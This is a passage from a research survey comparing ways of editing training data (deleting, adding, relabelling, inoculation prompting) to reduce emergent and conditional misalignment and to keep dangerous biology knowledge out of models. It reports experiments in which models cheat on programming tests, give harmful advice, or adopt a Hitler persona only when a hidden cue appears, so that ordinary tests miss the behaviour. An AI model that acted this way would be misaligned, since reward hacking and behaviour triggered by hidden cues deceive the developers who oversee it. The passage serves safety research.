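GPT-4o did almost as badly with 20% insecure code as with 90%. The conversations looked nothing like the coding tasks, so in both cases almost every training example that resembled a coding task was bad. The researchers offer a similar explanation, which is that fine-tuning can change a model's general tendencies and can also teach tendencies specific to one context, such as a code template. Harmless data from other contexts mainly reduces the general change.

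Training on the conversations afterwards left much less misbehaviour than mixing them in. The remaining 0.41% came mainly from two of the eight questions. This model matched the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test, so a developer using only ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong.

### Framing bad examples as requested

Inoculation prompting is a form of relabelling. The developer keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied this to data that included solutions that cheat on programming tests. The trained models picked up less of the cheating and still learned to program. The researchers think this works because a model that already cheats when told to has little to learn from examples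 of cheating on request.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) coined the name in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals.

Inoculation prompting also works on models whose pretraining text included good examples of AI behaviour. In tests by Tice and colleagues, such examples gave no clear protection by themselves. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in two 6.9-billion-parameter models with alignment pretraining, and did the same in an unfiltered model of that size.

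Part of this success may come from tying the behaviour to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can make a model show what it has learned only when that prompt is present. If so, a low rate of bad behaviour without the prompt is poor evidence that the model didn't learn it.

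*Conditional misalignment* describes a GPT-4.1 model trained on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When a question used the same formatting as those 90 answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but it did so nearly every time when they restored the instruction. The persona also came back fairly often when they told the model never to adopt an unexpected character. A second framing instruction worked better, and only prompts close to its meaning brought the persona back.

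The source of the training answers also matters. The researchers trained each of three models once on its own wrong answers to trivia questions and once on another model's. The training prompts included an instruction to answer wrongly, and the researchers kept that instruction when they then asked the models the eight general questions.

| Model | Misaligned after training on another model's answers | Misaligned after training on its own answers |
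|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Training a model on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 greatly, GPT-4.1 partly and Qwen3-32B hardly at all. In a separate experiment with insecure code for teaching purposes, the same method eliminated GPT-4.1's conditional misalignment. Written reasoning also helped. After training on another model's answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when the training answers included reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it. The reasoning often explains that the user wants a wrong answer, which may make the framing more convincing.

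Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its commercial models, and it reported a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment. During this training, the models learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning. The trivia experiments suggest that inoculation prompting leaves less conditional misalignment under those conditions than in ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test reinforcement learning.

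### When clean data brings out the behaviour

In the mixing experiments, the bad data was harmful by itself, and the harmless data limited where the harm appeared. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which bad data does little until researchers add clean data.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on sets of 970 examples. The bad examples showed an assistant exploiting how a task was scored, under a framing prompt that asked it to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary prompt. They then asked general questions under each prompt.

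| Training set | Misaligned under the framing prompt | Misaligned under the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 970 bad examples | 6.7% | Close to the untrained model |
| 194 bad and 776 clean examples | 15.7% | 4.5% |

Replacing four-fifths of the bad examples with clean ones more than doubled the rate under the framing prompt and left the ordinary rate almost unchanged. The researchers reported each run's results from the stage of training with the highest rate, which inflates the figures slightly. But training on clean examples alone gave only 5.4% by the same method, so this inflation cannot explain the rise to 15.7%.

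The clean data had its full effect only when it resembled the bad data. When general instructions replaced the matched clean answers, the rate under the framing prompt was 9.7%. With school mathematics problems instead, it was 6.0%, no higher than with the bad data alone.

### How the cue gets the blame

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each possible cause contributes to an outcome. Every bad example contains both the task and the cue, so the bad behaviour could be linked to either. Training favours the link that requires the smaller change to the model. This is the link to the task, because the task shapes the whole example and the cue is only a small part of it. A tester who asks about something else therefore sees almost none of the bad behaviour, even when the prompt includes the cue.

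Clean examples contain the task without the cue or the bad behaviour. They are evidence that the task is not to blame, which leaves the cue. If *B* is the number of bad examples and *G* the number of clean ones, the share of the behaviour that the model attributes to the cue is:

share = 1 / (1 + c/B + c/(a + qG))

Here *q* measures how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants *a* and *c* express how strongly training resists blaming the task and the cue, measured in numbers of examples. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 bad examples and perfectly matched clean ones, the regression gives:

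| Clean examples | Blame on the task | Blame on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

The two shares do not add up to 100% because training also keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If the clean examples are unrelated, *q* is 0 and the blame stays at its level in the top row, no matter how many clean examples are added.

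An experiment with a harmless behaviour in the same study shows the pattern in the table. Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer in German, but never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name that had appeared with the original 5,000, and never otherwise. The table's constants were only illustrative, so the closeness of 72% to its 76% means little. Better evidence is that removing the name from the training prompts eliminated the German answers in all nine versions the researchers tried.

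Measurements inside the models also fit the explanation. When a model was trained only on the German speaker's lists, its internal activity shifted slightly towards German on every prompt, but too little to affect its answers. In the model trained on the mixture, the shift was strong but occurred only when the name appeared.

The regression implies that bad examples alone should never teach the behaviour, but 50,000 of them were enough to teach it to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The effect also doesn't occur with all bad data. When Clarke and colleagues used risky financial advice, the bad examples alone made the model broadly misaligned. When the bad examples carried a cue, adding clean data left misalignment at around 50% on prompts with the cue and removed it from other prompts, much as in *Conditional misalignment*.

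### Good examples in the same context

If the model has learned to link the bad behaviour to the cue, the training data lacks examples of good behaviour with the cue present. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested adding such examples, using Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the model on bad security, legal or medical advice and added good answers to everyday questions, equal to 20% of the bad data. In a second version, they put a sentence from the fine-tuning prompts next to half of the everyday questions and left the good answers unchanged. For example, a user might mention security alerts on a laptop and then ask about something unrelated.

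| Added data | Without a cue, all three subjects | Security cue | Legal cue | Medical cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% to 38% | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Good answers to everyday questions | 1.9% to 5.6% | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| The same, half with a matching context | 1.2% to 6.0% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The two kinds of added data produced similar rates of misalignment without a cue, so an ordinary test could not have told them apart. With a cue, misalignment was between a seventh and a fifth as high with the better kind as with the other. Using context sentences from everyday conversations gave about three-quarters of this improvement, so the good examples did not have to match the bad ones exactly.

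Even with the better data, the model still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when Mai and Kaczér asked it directly for security, legal or medical advice. They had meant to leave this narrow behaviour alone while stopping it from spreading, and they largely succeeded. A developer who wants to remove the bad advice itself would also need to add good answers to such requests.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found similar results for inoculation prompting in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They kept the framing prompt on bad examples but showed the clean ones more often and under varied ordinary prompts. In all six experiments, this reduced misbehaviour under prompts that did not ask for it. They then replaced up to half of the bad answers under the framing prompt with clean ones, and the bad behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion. This is a form of swapping,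 which also worked better than deletion in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026).

Good examples can also cause bad behaviour in a context they do not cover. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on appropriate advice to keep and share research data. The models then gave bad advice about people's private data in 12% to 31% of answers, up from at most 2.4%. On the usual questions for emergent misalignment, fewer than 1% of their answers were bad. Adding general safety examples did not reliably reduce the bad privacy advice, even at four times the amount of the original data, but adding good examples about privacy did.

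### Testing for a narrower context

A comparison of adding and deleting can mislead if it uses only ordinary questions. Addition leaves the bad text in the corpus, so a model that scores well may have changed its general behaviour, or it may still misbehave, but in fewer contexts. Deletion avoids this problem only if it removes nearly all the bad text, because any bad documents the filter misses also remain mixed in with mostly clean text.

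A better test is to ask the model each question twice, once plainly and once with a cue from the bad text. The original model should answer the same questions, because some cues can lead any model to answer badly. An unrelated cue is also a useful control. Mai and Kaczér used sentences about topics such as reorganising recipe cards, which raised misalignment far less than sentences about the training subject. In the earlier example of ten documents about shutdown, a developer who added stories set in offices would also need to test the model in the role of a ship's computer, like the one that locks out its crew in the novel.

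Such tests require knowing what the bad text looks like, and the Hitler experiment shows that effective cues can be hard to guess. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a way to search for them. In Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that best revived a suppressed behaviour produced internal activity similar to that of the training prompts. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did. But the study covered only two behaviours, and no search can prove that it has found every cue.

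*Conditional misalignment* and *Homeopathic Learning* both studied fine-tuning on purpose-built datasets, and neither tested pretraining. In those datasets, a single feature often separated bad examples from good ones. Web stories about hostile machines vary far more, and many share their settings with stories about helpful machines. The aligned documents of Tice and colleagues also placed AI systems in the kinds of situation where other texts show them misbehaving. These documents resemble the context-matched examples of Mai and Kaczér more than general good conversation, so they may be less likely to leave the bad behaviour in place for certain prompts.

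The evidence closest to pretraining comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who used midtraining documents about a named mode in which AI systems may misbehave. Outside the mode, the rate of risky advice rose from 21% to 38% when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 43% when it mentioned a simulation and 51% when it mentioned quarantine. After such midtraining, words related to the mode can therefore make bad behaviour more likely even outside it. However, the researchers deliberately tied the behaviour to the mode, so this does not show that ordinary good documents would have the same effect.

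## When is deleting the better choice, and what does each cost?

Deleting text works better for removing knowledge than for changing dispositions. A model can tell a lie it has never read about, because it can learn how to deceive from many other texts about people. But if a developer finds and removes the documents that explain a laboratory technique, the model will be much less able to describe it, since the remaining text usually doesn't supply that information.

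### Keeping a model ignorant

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured success with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. Tice and colleagues later used the unfiltered model as their starting point, so the two studies filtered the same web corpus for different things.

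To build the blocklist, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subjects. They kept 6,178 terms and deleted every document that contained at least two of them, which came to 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. In a second version, a classifier checked the flagged midtraining documents and cleared nearly half.

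| Version | Biology, options shown together | Biology, options rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The first test leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the second, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering did not clearly lower general ability, measured as the average of four benchmarks.

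Filtering also made the removed knowledge hard to restore. The researchers tried fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subjects, as someone who had downloaded a model might. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, because the method had only masked the knowledge. The same fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, since they had never learned most of it.

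Filtering gave no such protection against bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that Maini and colleagues had trained on web text filtered for harmful content in general, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, while tendencies such as toxicity or going along with harmful requests require no precise knowledge. They call this speculation, but it fits the results of Tice and colleagues, whose filter removed a similar share of the same corpus and lost most of its benefit after ordinary post-training.

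So far, filtering has worked better on larger models, even though they might be expected to infer more of what was removed. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size. When they removed individual tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with a 30th of the computation, and did more damage to knowledge of neighbouring biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, whereas researchers have found the opposite with toxic text.

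### Why added text cannot do this job

A developer could leave the dangerous papers in the corpus and add thousands of documents in which an AI system declines to discuss them. That would change what the model tends to do with its knowledge, but it wouldn't remove the knowledge, and anyone able to fine-tune the model could undo the change.

Adding false facts is more direct, but the true documents would contradict them, and Wang, Griffin and colleagues found that contradictory documents weakened planted beliefs. O'Brien and colleagues tried false facts after filtering, when conditions were more favourable. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the research papers with subtle errors in one set and blatant errors in the other, and mixed the results into midtraining. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the models' scores on the biology tests often rose.

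The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well on multiple-choice questions, and that papers rewritten one at a time did not add up to a coherent false account. The experiment did not test adding false papers without deleting true ones. But false papers did not help even when most of the true ones were gone, so they are unlikely to work when all of the true ones are present.

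### Where ignorance fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so it complements filtering. No combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An AI agent with a search tool could also look up much of what its developer had removed.

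Retraining is also cheap for anyone who has the right text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the effect of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They tested models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins, and the gap widened as the models grew. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

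Neither estimate includes the cost of finding the text. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but dangerous laboratory knowledge may be harder to collect. The fairly harmless dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their makers over $200,000. The cost of retraining also rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

Anthropic has been less optimistic that filtering would protect against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, said that removing only closely related text had a fairly small effect, and that removing enough to matter would probably have taken out a broad range of useful biology and chemistry. He gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how far this conflicts with *Deep Ignorance*. But a company selling a capable model to scientists has more to lose from a broad filter than a research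 group testing a small model.

### Whether to delete text about AI

Tice and colleagues do not recommend filtering out discussion of AI. Filtering has only a small benefit after post-training, and they expect that a model trained without this text would understand AI risk poorly, making it less useful for safety research and for advising governments or the public.

Critics of filtering add that a model learns from the same text which actions by an AI system people consider wrong. Without that context, they argue, a model that found a way to cheat during training would be more likely to draw bad lessons from it. There is a little evidence against this, since the model trained on filtered text did not become consistently more misaligned than the others after fine-tuning on harmful advice. But the experiment did not include cheating on a task, which is different from harmful advice.

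A forum post from September 2026 urges developers both to filter out or reduce stories about hostile machines and safety research about scheming ones, and to generate millions of documents about AI systems that help and protect people. The proposal is based on the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, and its author expects several imperfect measures to work better together than one alone.

The evidence for generating documents is much stronger than the evidence for filtering. When Tice and colleagues combined the two, filtering brought no consistent benefit after post-training.

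Filtering has a clearer use in research. Suppose a model seeks power in tests, and researchers want to know whether it is imitating machines in stories. They could train a second model without those stories. If the second model sought power just as often, imitation would be a poor explanation.

*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Tice, November 2026) proposes filtering out a narrow class of facts about how developers train and test models. This would remove knowledge rather than change a disposition.

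### Computing costs

Deleting documents from a pretraining corpus requires a full training run, which took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU hours each time. Adding documents to an existing base model takes far less compute. Their continued pretraining used one billion tokens instead of 550 billion and kept nearly all the benefit of adding aligned text throughout training. If GPU time is proportional to the number of tokens, that stage took less than 40 GPU hours.

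Generating the documents takes extra compute. Tice and colleagues produced about 11 billion tokens with six language models. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest size of open model they used, would have needed about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to write everything. That is about 2% of the 3.14 × 10²² operations that O'Brien and colleagues calculate for a full training run. Any reasoning the models did before writing would raise the figure. But a developer could generate less text, because half of the documents showed misaligned systems, which a developer would not need, and continued pretraining used only half a billion tokens.

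Running a filter also takes little computation, at most 0.83% of what a training run used in *Deep Ignorance*. But filtering occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, which is nearly a fifth of the 15,600 GPU hours that a training run took.

### Text lost by mistake

A filter that misses almost nothing will also delete a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of those on the unwanted subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those subjects. That share is probably lower on the web, where such documents are rarer. Used alone, the blocklist deleted 8.42% of the corpus. When the researchers had the classifier check the flagged web documents at an ordinary threshold, they deleted only 0.94%. If the classifier was right, the blocklist alone removed about eight harmless documents for every relevant one.

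Choosing replacement documents carefully can limit the loss of general knowledge. In the version with a classifier, the researchers replaced the deleted midtraining documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. This model scored 44.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 43.2% for the model filtered by the blocklist alone and 44.9% for the unfiltered model.

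Developers with more computing power may lose more by deleting text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computation, training language models without a quality filter can give the best results.

### Effects on general ability

Tice and colleagues tested their post-trained models on seven ordinary benchmarks. The table shows scores on three of them and the average of all seven, on a scale from 0 to 1.

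| Version | MMLU | School science | Physical common sense | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Filtered | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Aligned text throughout | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Aligned text in midtraining only | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Aligned text in continued pretraining only | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Deletion lowered the average score by one point, and addition lowered it by two to four. With one run per version, the researchers could not measure how much these scores vary by chance. Results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest they could vary by a couple of points. One filtered model averaged 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered one, mainly because it was better at predicting the last word of a passage, and removing biology papers is unlikely to have caused that.

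The drops of 11 points in school science and physical common sense are harder to dismiss as noise. Tice and colleagues point out that the makers of the web corpus had tuned it for several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. Adding the aligned text late lowered the scores on these two tests less, though it lowered MMLU more.

### Choosing an edit

These drawbacks matter most in pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can delete, add or swap examples without training a new base model, so the choice depends mainly on what works, as in Engels and Nanda's swaps. The table gives the edit best supported by current evidence in each case, though most of that evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones.

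| What the developer wants to change | Can the developer find the source documents? | Stage | Edit the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a dangerous subject | Yes, they are a small part of the corpus | Pretraining and midtraining | Deletion, with other safeguards in case someone supplies the text later |
| How an AI system acts in high-stakes situations | No, many kinds of text contribute | Throughout pretraining, or continued pretraining | Addition of documents about similar situations |
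| Toxic language | Mostly, with a classifier | Pretraining | Relabelling or rewriting, followed by correction |
| A habit copied from a teacher model | Only in part | Supervised fine-tuning | Swapping in another model's answers |
| Bad behaviour from one separate dataset | Yes | Supervised fine-tuning | Deletion |
| Bad behaviour that returns with a known cue | Yes, or at least their context | Supervised fine-tuning | Addition of good examples that contain the cue |
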